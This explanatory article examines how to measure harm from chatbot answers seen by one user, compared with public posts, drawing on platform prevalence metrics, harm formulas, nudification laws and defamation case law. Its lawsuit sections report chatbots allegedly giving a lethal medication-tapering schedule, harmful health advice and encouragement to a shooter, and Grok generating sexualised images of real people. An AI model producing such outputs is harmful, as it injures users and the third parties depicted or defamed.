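# Measuring harm from AI answers that only one user sees

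## Private answers, public posts and how harm from each is counted

Companies that build AI chatbots test them for harmful answers, while companies that run social networks measure how much harmful content their users see. Most methods for measuring harmful content were developed for posts, which can have any number of readers. It is not obvious how to apply them to a chatbot's answer, which normally only one person reads, in private.

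A homeowner asks a chatbot whether a local roofer is any good, and the chatbot falsely replies that a court convicted the roofer of fraud in 2021. Somebody posts the same sentence on a neighbourhood page, where 5,000 people see it. Should a safety evaluation, which tests how often a model produces harmful material, give the answer and the post the same score? If not, should the post count 5,000 times as much, or ten times?

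The chatbot's reply is a *private output*, meaning a model's answer shown only to the user who asked for it. The post is *broadcast content*, which covers any post, article, video or public reply that many people can see without asking for it individually. The roofer is a *third party*, a person or business other than the user that an answer is about or that its reader may affect. *Severity* (g) is the harm done by each reader who accepts the content, meaning they believe it or act on it. If the homeowner believes the chatbot and hires someone else, g is roughly the value of one lost roofing job.

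An *exposure* is one person reading or viewing one piece of content once. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts views separately from viewers. Someone who looks at the same post every morning for a week adds seven views, and so seven exposures, but only one viewer.

### Between private and public

Much AI output falls between the homeowner's chat window and the neighbourhood page. AI summaries in search results are near the private end, because each searcher sees the short generated answer on their own screen, above the links. But the searcher may have wanted only web pages, and the many people who type the same popular query can all get similar text, even though no single summary is public.

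*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Six in ten said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. Fewer adults used chatbots (49%, including 24% who used them at least once a day). The full results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), show that 42% of all adults use chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news.

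Pew asked whether people "ever" do these things, so someone who glances at one summary a month counts the same as someone who reads twenty a day. The figures show roughly how many people could receive a false answer, but not the number of exposures.

On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok in a thread, and its reply appears there for everyone. These replies are broadcast content by definition, but their audience is often tiny. *Asking Grok* (2026) analyses 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies, and the median reply received 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. A handful of replies under viral posts might each collect many thousands of impressions and could make up most of the total exposure, which the median would not show.

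These replies also arrive quickly, usually on posts that lack other checks. *Fact-check?* (2026) counts 30,390 Grok answers on 29,294 posts, with a median delay of 59 seconds. Only 968 of those posts displayed a Community Note, a correction written by X users.

A conversation with an AI starts as a private output, but it may become broadcast content if the user shares it by link, because anyone with the link can open it. Only one friend might read it, or the link might end up in a popular post. An evaluator cannot tell which from the text of the answer.

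### What model tests count

Developers usually report harm as a share of prompts, the messages that users send. Anthropic did so in the September 2026 system card, or safety report, for its Claude Fable 5.1 model. Testers sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, then calculated the harmless response rate, which is the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the requested harm. The rate was 94.67% when they reached the model directly through its programming interface and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds standing instructions to the conversation.

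The failure rate counts every failing answer equally, regardless of severity. Many of the failing answers actively discouraged drug use and failed only because they included procedural detail, yet each added as much to the rate as a complete set of instructions would have. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative.

The choice of prompts matters even more. OpenAI built its main test set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." A test made of harmful requests would leave out the homeowner's question about the roofer, because the question itself is harmless.

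*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys safety benchmarks and finds that 166 of them, or 79%, use the share of answers that pass or fail as their main or only measure. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a finer scale. A reasoning model graded answers at four levels, from negligible to high, according to the severity of the content and the likelihood of real-world harm. A moderate harm rates as "low" if it is unlikely and as "moderate" if the likelihood is non-trivial. This scale is better than pass or fail, but none of its four level descriptions includes how many people the harm would reach.

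### What platforms count

Social networks start from views. Their measure is *prevalence*, the share of all views that fall on violating content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define it for the image-sharing site Pinterest. Without their subscript for the day, the formula is:

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

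Here $C_j$ is the number of views that item $j$ received that day, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the rules and 0 otherwise. A violating post that nobody sees adds nothing to the top of the fraction. The false post about the roofer adds 5,000 if it breaks the rules.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 20 of every 10,000 views. Meta's *Prevalence* explains the method. Meta samples views, and reviewers label the content in each one as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same sample, and a third settles any disagreement. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them. It publishes a range to reflect 95% confidence, or only an upper limit where violations are too rare to estimate. Because Meta samples views,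 popular posts turn up more often. Facebook (2019) described a post with a million views as a million times more likely to enter the sample.

Violations are rare, so this method requires labelling many views to find a few examples. A random sample of 10,000 views at Facebook's rate contains only about 20. Pinterest instead draws items with a probability that rises with both their views and a risk score from its safety software, and a language model labels them. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its probability of being drawn, so that oversampling risky items does not inflate the result. In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that this sampling method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone.

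The resulting number depends on the rules and on the reviewers who apply them. YouTube's equivalent measure, the violative view rate, was 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that the rate then rose slightly after the company tightened its policy on online gambling. On Instagram, measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

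Two of Meta's choices matter a good deal for private outputs. Meta assumes that the impact of violating content is proportional to its views. It also excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct from the measurement, so the figure does not cover the part of its services most like a chat with a model.

### Why the two rates cannot be compared directly

Comparing 5% of prompts with 0.2% of views is flawed, and it makes the chatbot look very bad. A small example with invented numbers illustrates the problem.

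A tester sends a model 1,000 difficult prompts, and 50 of the answers break the rules. In ordinary use, only one prompt in 10,000 is this difficult, and the model answers all the others without breaking the rules. So out of 10 million answers in ordinary use, 1,000 respond to difficult prompts and 50 break the rules. A small social network has 1,000 posts on a given day, and 50 of them break the rules. Those 50 get ten views each, and all 1,000 posts together get 500,000. On another day everything is the same, except that one of the 50 gets 20,000 views.

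| Invented case | Violating items | Share of items | Violating exposures | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | 50 of 1,000 answers | 5% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Same model in ordinary use | 50 of 10,000,000 answers | 0.0005% | 50 of 10,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| Social network, quiet day | 50 of 1,000 posts | 5% | 500 of 500,000 | 0.1% |
| Social network, one bad post spreads | 50 of 1,000 posts | 5% | 20,490 of 519,990 | 3.9% |

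Three of the four rows have the same share of bad items, and that share gives no hint of how many people saw them.

If every answer has exactly one reader, then $C_j = 1$ throughout the prevalence formula, and the fraction reduces to violating answers divided by all answers. For private outputs, the violation rate and the prevalence would therefore be equal if testers drew their prompts at random from real use. They generally don't, because a random sample would contain almost no difficult cases. In the example, the whole gap between 5% and 0.0005% comes from the choice of prompts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that, in real use, some categories of harmful query are orders of magnitude more common than others, so similar refusal rates can go with very different amounts of exposure.

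Even a like-for-like rate would not show which service does more harm. The chatbot's 0.0005% is 200 times lower than the network's 0.1%. But if the chatbot gives a billion answers while the network gets its 500,000 views, the chatbot accounts for 5,000 violating exposures and the network for 500. Exposures may also differ in severity, yet a gory photograph and instructions for injecting a drug each count as one.

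### Two opposite errors

An evaluator who counts violating outputs gives one point to the chatbot's answer about the roofer and one point to the post. This treats every bad output as equal, however many people see it. That is hard to defend when 5,000 people saw the post and some of them were probably looking for a roofer.

An evaluator who counts only views can understate the harm from a private answer. The post had 5,000 readers and the answer had one, but that one reader was about to hire a roofer and had asked about this one in particular. Suppose that ten of the post's readers were also about to hire this roofer, and that everyone believes what they read. The roofer then loses ten jobs because of the post and one because of the answer. The right ratio for this harm is therefore 10 to 1, far from both 1 to 1 and 5,000 to 1.

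This result depends entirely on the invented figure of ten prospective customers. If 1,000 of the post's readers had been prospective customers, the view count would have been a much better guide. The size of the audience hardly matters for some other harms, such as a wrong dose of medicine that injures the one user who takes it. The chatbot may also be giving other users the same false answer about the roofer, in which case its total is more than one exposure.

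### Breadth of harm in a developer's own rules

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists eight considerations that bear on how much weight a potential harm deserves. One is "The breadth of the harm and how many people are affected", and the document adds that wide-scale societal harms are generally worse than local or contained ones. The probability of the harm, its severity, the consent of the person at risk and the vulnerability of those involved are separate items. Anthropic does not assign weights to the items. A narrow harm therefore counts somewhat less, but nothing in the list excuses a severe harm because it falls on one person.

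The wording leaves open whether the breadth of a private answer is the one user who reads it or everyone who gets the same answer. Another passage favours counting everyone. Anthropic recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and looking for the best response to the whole group, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". It adds that some tasks might be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others.

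That exercise is about what users intend, and Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. It doesn't cover false statements about third parties, but the same reasoning carries over fairly naturally. The relevant group would be everyone who might ask about the roofer, not just the homeowner who did. Anthropic is more explicit about influence over opinions. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have a much larger effect on society than one individual doing the same.

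Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists scale, affected populations, likelihood and duration among the factors the company considers. The harmless response rate in the company's system card does not account for any of them.

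## Which harms depend on how many people see an output

An evaluator has to identify the kind of harm before deciding how much a small audience matters. A roofer loses more work when more people see a damaging answer about their business, but a patient who takes a wrong dose is harmed just as much if no one else sees the answer.

An *audience discount* lowers a private output's harm score because few people see it. It is appropriate for only some harms, and plotting harm against the number of readers helps to identify them.

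### Reputation and public knowledge

For reputation the curve is roughly a straight line. Suppose n people read a false claim, a fraction r of them are in a position to act on it, and each of those accepts it with probability a. If each acceptance costs the victim g, the expected harm is:

$$H(n) = g \times a \times r \times n$$

For the homeowner, r = 1, and for the neighbourhood post, r = 0.002 (ten prospective customers among 5,000 readers). If each prospective customer has a 50% chance of accepting the claim, the expected loss is half a job from the private answer and five jobs from the post.

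The line eventually flattens, because a roofer who does 40 jobs a year cannot lose more than 40 a year. The line also leaves out differences between relevant readers. One reader who works at the roofer's bank could do more damage than dozens of homeowners, and courts in defamation cases consider who read a statement as well as how many people did.

The expected harm to public knowledge also grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who believe a false claim, although the actual harm may not look proportional afterwards. For example, a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn from an election might persuade some supporters to stay at home. If the candidate would otherwise have won by 2,000 votes, the claim changes the result only if more than 2,000 supporters stay at home. But nobody knows the margin in advance, so each further person who believes the claim adds a similar, small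 chance of changing the result.

### Harm to the person who asked

In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who had died earlier that year sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Law360 reports the filing in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The case is new, and the court has not made findings on these allegations.

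If the allegations are true, one reader was enough for the full harm to occur. A larger audience would not have made the schedule any more dangerous for her.

Other plaintiffs describe the same pattern. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families and users, announced three suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often such harm occurs, but the claims show what kind of harm a private answer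 could do.

For one private answer, the expected harm to the user is g × a, regardless of audience size. If the same tapering schedule were published as a post, it would harm each patient who followed it, so total harm would rise with readership. The total should therefore include every victim, but harm to a single user should still count in full.

Someone who asks an AI about a health risk is also far more likely to face that risk than someone reading a public page. A person who asks how to stop taking an epilepsy drug probably takes it or looks after someone who does. If only one in 200 readers of a general health page takes the drug, the page would reach an average of one such patient for every 200 readers.

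### Dangerous instructions and the one capable reader

Some answers harm people who never see them. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. On her account, answers read by one person contributed to the harm of others. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

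The same is true of instructions for causing mass harm. Most people who receive them will do nothing, because they lack the skill, the materials or any wish to hurt anyone. What matters is whether at least one recipient is both capable and willing. Call the probability that any given recipient is such a person c. The chance that one recipient is not is 1 − c, and if recipients are independent of each other, the chance that none of n recipients is such a person is (1 − c)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one is:

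$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - c)^n$$

With c at one in a million, the results are:

| Recipients (n) | Chance of at least one capable and willing reader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% |

While c × n is small, risk rises almost in proportion to the number of recipients, so 100 times as many recipients means about 100 times the risk. The curve then levels off. Going from ten million recipients to twenty million adds almost no risk, because at least one capable and willing reader almost certainly has the instructions already.

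The table's huge discount for a private answer assumes that c is the same for private answers and public posts, but people who ask for dangerous instructions are not a random sample of people who scroll past a post. Suppose c is one in 10,000 among those who ask. A thousand private answers then carry the same 9.5% risk as a post with 100,000 random readers. If the person asking is a trained specialist who has already decided to act, c is close to 1 and a single answer is enough. Privacy may also increase the risk, since no one else can see the exchange and raise the alarm.

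The formula makes two other assumptions, which matter less. The first is that capable readers do not cluster. If they do cluster, for instance in one extremist forum, a random audience is less likely to include any of them, even with the same average c. The second is that the first capable reader does all the damage. If every capable reader would cause a separate disaster, a better measure is the expected number of capable readers, c × n, which does not level off and reaches ten at ten million recipients.

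Neither version accounts for readers who could have found the instructions elsewhere. For them the answer adds less harm, perhaps none.

### Sexual images of real people

The hardest case to classify is a sexual image of a real person made without that person's consent. AI "nudification" tools turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic picture of the person naked. If the user never shares the picture, it is a private output about a third party that only the user sees. The difficulty is whether making the picture already harms the person in it, or whether the harm occurs only when the user shares it.

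On one view, using a person's likeness to make a sexual image without permission is wrong even if nobody else sees the image. On the other, the image does not harm its subject until she learns of it or it spreads.

Three women testified to Minnesota legislators in February 2026 about what happened after a man they knew and trusted made sexual images of them and of dozens of others. One was six months pregnant when she found out, and she stopped going to work because she did not know where the images were. Another was afraid to leave her house for weeks. The third missed two months of work and went into debt. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office summarises their accounts in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

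For the first two women, much of the distress began with the discovery and continued because they could not know who had seen the images. It did not depend on any count of viewers. Still, the testimony does not isolate the harm of making an image, since fear of sharing was a large part of what they described, and the third woman said that convincing images of her are online for good. A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

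$$H = h_0 + q \times d + h_1 \times v$$

Here $h_0$ is the harm of making the image, q is the chance that the subject finds out, d is her distress if she does, v is the number of other people who see the image, and $h_1$ is the harm from each viewer. The formula has no term for acceptance because an image can humiliate someone even when viewers know it is fake.

The philosophical dispute is only about $h_0$, so an evaluator who sets it to zero still has to count the middle term. If users privately make images of 1,000 people and 2% of those people find out, 20 people are in a position similar to that of the Minnesota witnesses, even if nobody shares the images.

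### Laws on making and laws on sharing

Legislators differ on whether making such an image is itself a crime. It is in England and Wales, where section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that they do. Prosecutors need not show that anyone else saw the image. Requesting one is also an offence, even if nobody ever makes it. Proving a reasonable excuse is a defence. The Ministry of Justice (2026) brought the section into force on 6 February 2026. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin, attributes this to the controversy over Grok.

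*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act now prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation". Because the person must consent to the image being made, the ban can apply even if the user never shares it. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. A day later, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

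Minnesota also targeted the tool, with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026 and bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create such images. xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued on free-speech grounds. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI conceded that the state probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from creating and distributing nude images of others without consent, but objected that the law punishes platforms for helping to make protected speech. Its examples of protected speech included satirical pictures of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk.

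A federal judge refused to block the law in September, writing that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in "curbing the generation of those images" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). But he did not decide the free-speech question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

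US federal law on fake intimate images applies mainly to publication. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable adult online without consent, and prosecutors must show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. Consent to making an image does not count as consent to publishing it. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act also punishes threats to publish, so it can apply to some images that nobody has shared.

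| Law | Conduct it covers | Must anyone share the image? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2025 Act | Creating or requesting an image | No | Six months in prison, a fine or both |
| EU AI Act | Selling, putting into service or using the tool | No | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Minnesota (on hold) | Letting users generate images | No | $500,000 per unlawful access or download |
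| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing an image of an adult | Yes | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports xAI's calculation that a business whose users made 100,000 nudified images could owe $50 billion under Minnesota's law, no matter how few people saw them.

It is unclear how small an audience can be for sharing an image to count as publication under the US Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* points out that neither the Act nor the statute it amends defines "publish". Posting an image on X would clearly count, but it is less clear whether sending it to one friend would.

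These laws are weaker evidence about $h_0$ than they seem. A legislature might ban making images because it considers a private image harmful in itself, or because stopping an image at the source is far easier than removing every copy later. Minnesota relied partly on the second argument. The English offence of requesting an image, which applies even if nobody makes the image, also looks more like prevention than a judgment about harm already done.

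### What the Grok case can and cannot settle

On 23 January 2026 a South Carolina woman sued xAI in federal court in California under the name Jane Doe. In December 2025 xAI had added a feature to Grok that let X users tag the chatbot under someone's photograph and ask it to alter the picture. Grok then posted the result publicly.

In Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Doe's lawyers cite two estimates of the scale. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and the New York Times conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children over 11 days. "Sexualised" includes images of people in bikinis, so many of these images might not break the laws above.

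Doe alleges that xAI left out industry-standard safeguards. She also says X refused to take down the image of her, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (2026). No court has ruled on whether xAI is liable. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in late September a judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas.

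Both estimates cover only images that Grok posted on X. Researchers could count those because they were public, but there is no matching count of the images Grok made for users in private. Doe's proposed class is similarly limited to people in deepfakes "created and disseminated by Grok" (Top Class Actions, 2026), so someone whose image stayed in a private chat would apparently fall outside it.

Figures for dedicated nudification services show heavy use, but not how many images stay private. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites material from RAINN, a US organisation against sexual violence, which reports 200 million visits to 16 such websites in the first half of 2024. That figure doesn't measure how many images were made or how many users shared them. xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 over child-exploitation images, but that number doesn't separate private images from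 public ones either.

So nobody yet knows what share of these images stays private. The Grok case is unlikely to settle whether a private image does harm, because everyone in Doe's class has an image that Grok both made and posted.

### Where an audience discount is justified

An evaluator can reasonably discount harm to reputation and public knowledge when an answer is private. A severity score for a false accusation often assumes a public audience, and a private answer reaches only a small part of it. The discount should be based on how many readers would believe the claim and act on it. A discount based on views alone would be far too large, as the roofer's case shows.

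Harm to the user should get no discount, because the score for one injured person never depended on audience size. Dangerous instructions don't need a separate discount either, since n is already in the formula. It is difficult to choose c for the people who actually ask, and using a figure for the general public would make private answers look much safer than they are. For sexual images, a discount can reduce only the harm that comes from other viewers. Any harm from making the image stays at full value, and so does the risk that the subject finds out.

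One answer can cause several of these harms at once. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a neighbour poisoned the user's dog. The damage to the neighbour's reputation is small because only one person has heard the accusation. But that does not make the risk that the user attacks the neighbour small, and this risk may be the larger part of the total harm. The discount for a small audience therefore has to be applied to each harm separately, not to the answer as a whole.

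## How courts infer harm when few people saw a statement

Reputation is hard to measure because it exists in other people's opinions. An evaluator usually cannot find out what a reader thought of a roofer before and after seeing a false claim about them. Judges have the same difficulty in defamation cases, in which someone seeks damages for a statement that hurt their reputation. One reader is enough for such a case, because *publication* means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. A letter accusing the roofer of fraud is published once a single homeowner reads it.

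The closest legal precedents for an AI answer that only one user sees are defamation cases about statements that few people saw, such as an email to somebody's parents or a credit report with five recipients.

### From presumed damage to proof of harm

For more than three centuries, English courts presumed that a libel (a defamatory statement in writing or another lasting form) had damaged its victim. As Rolph explains in *Serious Harm to Reputation* (2026), the defendant could not rebut this presumption, and courts rarely looked at the claimant's actual reputation until they set damages. A publisher could lose even if the only reader had not believed the accusation.

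*Jameel v Dow Jones*, a 2005 decision of the English Court of Appeal, tested the presumption. The *Wall Street Journal*'s website had linked to a list of alleged early donors to al-Qaeda, and Yousef Jameel, a Saudi businessman, sued the publisher because he said the list named him. Only five subscribers in England had opened the list. Three were on Jameel's side of the dispute, and the other two did not know him and could not recall seeing his name. The court stopped the case as an abuse of its process. Under the resulting principle, as Rolph describes it, a court may halt a claim if there has been no real or substantial wrong and the cost of the case is grossly out of proportion to the vindication it could bring.

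The presumption of harm survived *Jameel*, which was about wasted litigation, and *Thornton v Telegraph Media Group*, where a High Court judge held that defamatory words must at least tend to cause substantial harm. The *Thornton* test still depended on the words themselves, not on how they affected anyone's opinion.

Parliament went further in section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013. Under its *serious harm test*, a statement is now defamatory only if its publication "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. For a for-profit business, the harm must include serious financial loss, so a roofing company that lost one ordinary job over one letter would probably fail the test.

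Courts then disagreed for several years about how much section 1 had changed the law. Bruno Lachaux had sued over British newspaper articles that reported his ex-wife's allegations of violence and abuse. The Court of Appeal thought serious harm could depend on the words' inherent tendency to damage a reputation. The UK Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd* (2019), although Lachaux still won. It held that serious harm is a question of fact that depends on both the words and their actual impact on the people who received them.

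Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, considered a grave allegation that reached only a few people, people who did not believe it, or people among whom the claimant had no reputation to lose. Such facts can defeat a claim under section 1, whereas under the old law they could only reduce the damages.

Australia began adopting a similar rule in 2021, as section 10A in most of its defamation statutes. Rolph notes that Western Australia has not joined, and that the Australian version makes serious harm a separate element of the claim instead of part of what "defamatory" means. Australia also repealed its defence of triviality at the same time, which had required the publisher to show that harm was unlikely. The person suing now has to show that the harm was serious.

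### What a court may infer

A claimant can prove serious harm without a witness who admits to thinking less of them. In Lachaux v Independent Print, the UK Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer serious harm from a combination of the meaning of the words, the claimant's situation, the circumstances of publication and the inherent probabilities.

The allegations against Lachaux were grave, and the newspapers had many readers. At least one reader in the UK knew him, and the articles had probably reached others who knew him or would meet him later. According to *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd*, a case report by the barristers' chambers 5RB, an article harms a person's reputation even with readers who know nothing else about them. This is relevant to private AI answers, since someone may well ask a chatbot about a tradesman because they know nothing about him.

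The claimant's situation can make the same words much more damaging. *Simon Blake & Ors v Laurence Fox* (2025), a Court of Appeal case, arose from an argument on Twitter in which Fox, an actor turned politician, called two men paedophiles. The trial judge found them especially vulnerable to that accusation. Both were gay men in public life who had worked with children, and an old slur associates gay men with child abuse. Each also shared a name with a convicted sex offender, so a reader who searched online would have found what looked like confirmation.

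"Inherent probabilities" means what readers were likely to think, given everything else the claimant has proved. The same trial judge warned that each inference needs supporting evidence, and that drawing inferences "is not a process of speculative guesswork".

### Fifty readers and half a million

Two English decisions from October 2025 concerned statements that reached audiences of very different sizes. In *Tattersall v Tattersall*, a widow wrote on Facebook that former friends were siding with her mother-in-law, whom she accused of trying to make her homeless and repeatedly lying about her. Gardner Leader's *Seriously, What's The Harm* (2025) reproduces the post. The mother-in-law sued, and the judge struck out her claim without a trial.

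Accounts of the post's audience size vary. JMW Solicitors' *Serious Harm* puts it at roughly 50 people the widow knew personally, and Milliner (2025), in *Defamation in the digital age*, also gives about fifty. But the post drew at least 57 reactions, and Solicitors Journal's *Tattersall v Tattersall* reports that the judge considered a figure of around 200 Facebook friends and thought even that was relatively modest.

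The other decision is the appeal in *Blake v Fox*. Three people had called Fox a racist, and he sued them in return. His lawyers estimated that the three tweets had 451,000, 739,000 and 766,000 impressions. An impression is one appearance of a tweet on a screen, so these are not counts of readers. The trial judge held that Fox had not proved serious harm. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding, holding that the only reasonable conclusion from the scale of publication and the seriousness of the allegation was that each tweet had seriously harmed his general reputation. The court sent the defences of truth and honest opinion back for a retrial, so Fox has not yet won. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear a further appeal (5RB, *Blake v Fox Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal*).

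The cases differed in the gravity of the accusation as well as the number of readers, and the Tattersall claim described the mother-in-law's distress at length but included little about anyone's opinion of her. Their outcomes therefore don't show that 50 readers are too few and 451,000 are enough. In the High Court's *Dhir v Saddler* (2017), the defendant told 80 people at a church meeting that Dhir had threatened to slit her throat. The defendant argued that 80 was too few. The judge disagreed, and the case summary *Slander damages reduced for conduct* quotes his reason, that in small-scale cases "it is the quality of the publishees not their quantity" that is likely to matter. He thought it mattered whether listeners could identify the claimant, so that the allegation would stick.

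A court can find serious harm even when a statement reached only one person. In *Sobrinho v Impresa Publishing SA* (2016), the judge said that serious harm is not a "numbers game" and that earlier cases had shown very serious harm from publication to one person. This doesn't mean such findings are common. Solicitors Journal's *Whittingham v Jones* describes a claim over two emails in a school dispute. The claimant could have relied on the chair of governors as a reader, presumably someone whose opinion mattered at the school, but the judge held that this could not support a viable case on serious harm.

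### Readers who had already made up their minds

Few defamation cases come closer to a private AI output than *Rader v Haines*. The parents of Rader's ex-partner sent his parents an email that, he said, accused him of stealing her car, stalking her and being violent towards her. A New South Wales court heard the case but applied English law because publication took place in England. Rader lost. The law firm Ashurst notes that the only readers were his parents, who already knew how bitter the relationship was.

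In 2022 the state's Court of Appeal upheld the result. It reasoned that even a grave accusation may do no serious harm if it reaches a few people who know the claimant well, are not inclined to believe it, and soon get over it.

In *Bode v Mundell*, the defendant had emailed allegations to a limited group, and direct evidence showed that nobody who read them believed them. Disbelief by the sole reader also mattered in *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American case about a chatbot's answer.

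A statement can also do less harm when its readers already think badly of the subject. In *MG v PJ* (2025), a Queensland Court of Appeal case, a man sued over allegations that he had abused his wife. Two of the possible readers were his daughters, who already thought that he drank too much and had been abusive. The trial judge thought it unlikely that the new allegations had changed their view.

An estimate that simply multiplies severity by acceptance can therefore overstate the harm. The daughters may well have believed every word, which would make acceptance high, but the statement made little or no difference to them. An evaluator should count only the readers whose opinion or behaviour the statement would change.

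English courts accept this reasoning only in part. The rule in *Dingle v Associated Newspapers* (1964) prevents a publisher from reducing its liability by pointing to others who published the same allegation. The trial judge in *Blake v Fox* had relied partly on 15 earlier tweets that called Fox a racist or used similar language, and the Court of Appeal held that she was wrong to infer from them that his reputation was already bad. The rule makes sense for liability, since otherwise ten newspapers could each blame the other nine. But an evaluator measuring how much harm one answer adds needs to know what its reader had already heard elsewhere.

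Whether readers believe a statement also depends on who makes it. The Court of Appeal accepted that an obvious opinion from someone taking sides in a public row can do less damage than a statement of fact. Simkins' *Family feud on social media* describes a case in which a man's "repetitive and obsessive" tweets may well have damaged his own credibility with his readers. A chatbot answer that calmly states a conviction as fact has neither weakness.

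### Police officers as readers

In *MG v PJ*, a man's brother-in-law and nephew reported him to the police in January 2023, saying that he had threatened and assaulted family members and had once grabbed his wife, who has dementia, by the throat. Officers issued two protection notices against him. Queensland law allows this only where an officer reasonably believes that domestic violence has occurred, so the judge accepted that the police had believed at least some of the allegations.

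The man still lost because the judge found some harm to his reputation, but not serious harm. The judge reasoned that police officers are professional and disinterested, and unlikely to care about the man's reputation except where it affected how they dealt with him. The appeal judges agreed, quoting an earlier decision that the police's job is to look for evidence, not to think worse of a suspect.

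His case had other weaknesses besides the officers' role. Only a few officers had heard the allegations, and he had given the police other reasons to think badly of him. Hours after the first notice, they caught him driving while very drunk, and he later obstructed an officer. It is hard to tell how much their role would have mattered if he had been blameless.

The court considered only what the officers thought of the man, but an evaluator should define harm more broadly. A protection notice is a serious consequence in itself, and if it had been based on a false chatbot answer, it would belong in an estimate of harm to third parties. A reader with a duty to investigate may be less likely to accept a false claim, but an officer who does accept one can do far more to the person it describes than a homeowner, who can only hire someone else.

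### Readers who never testify

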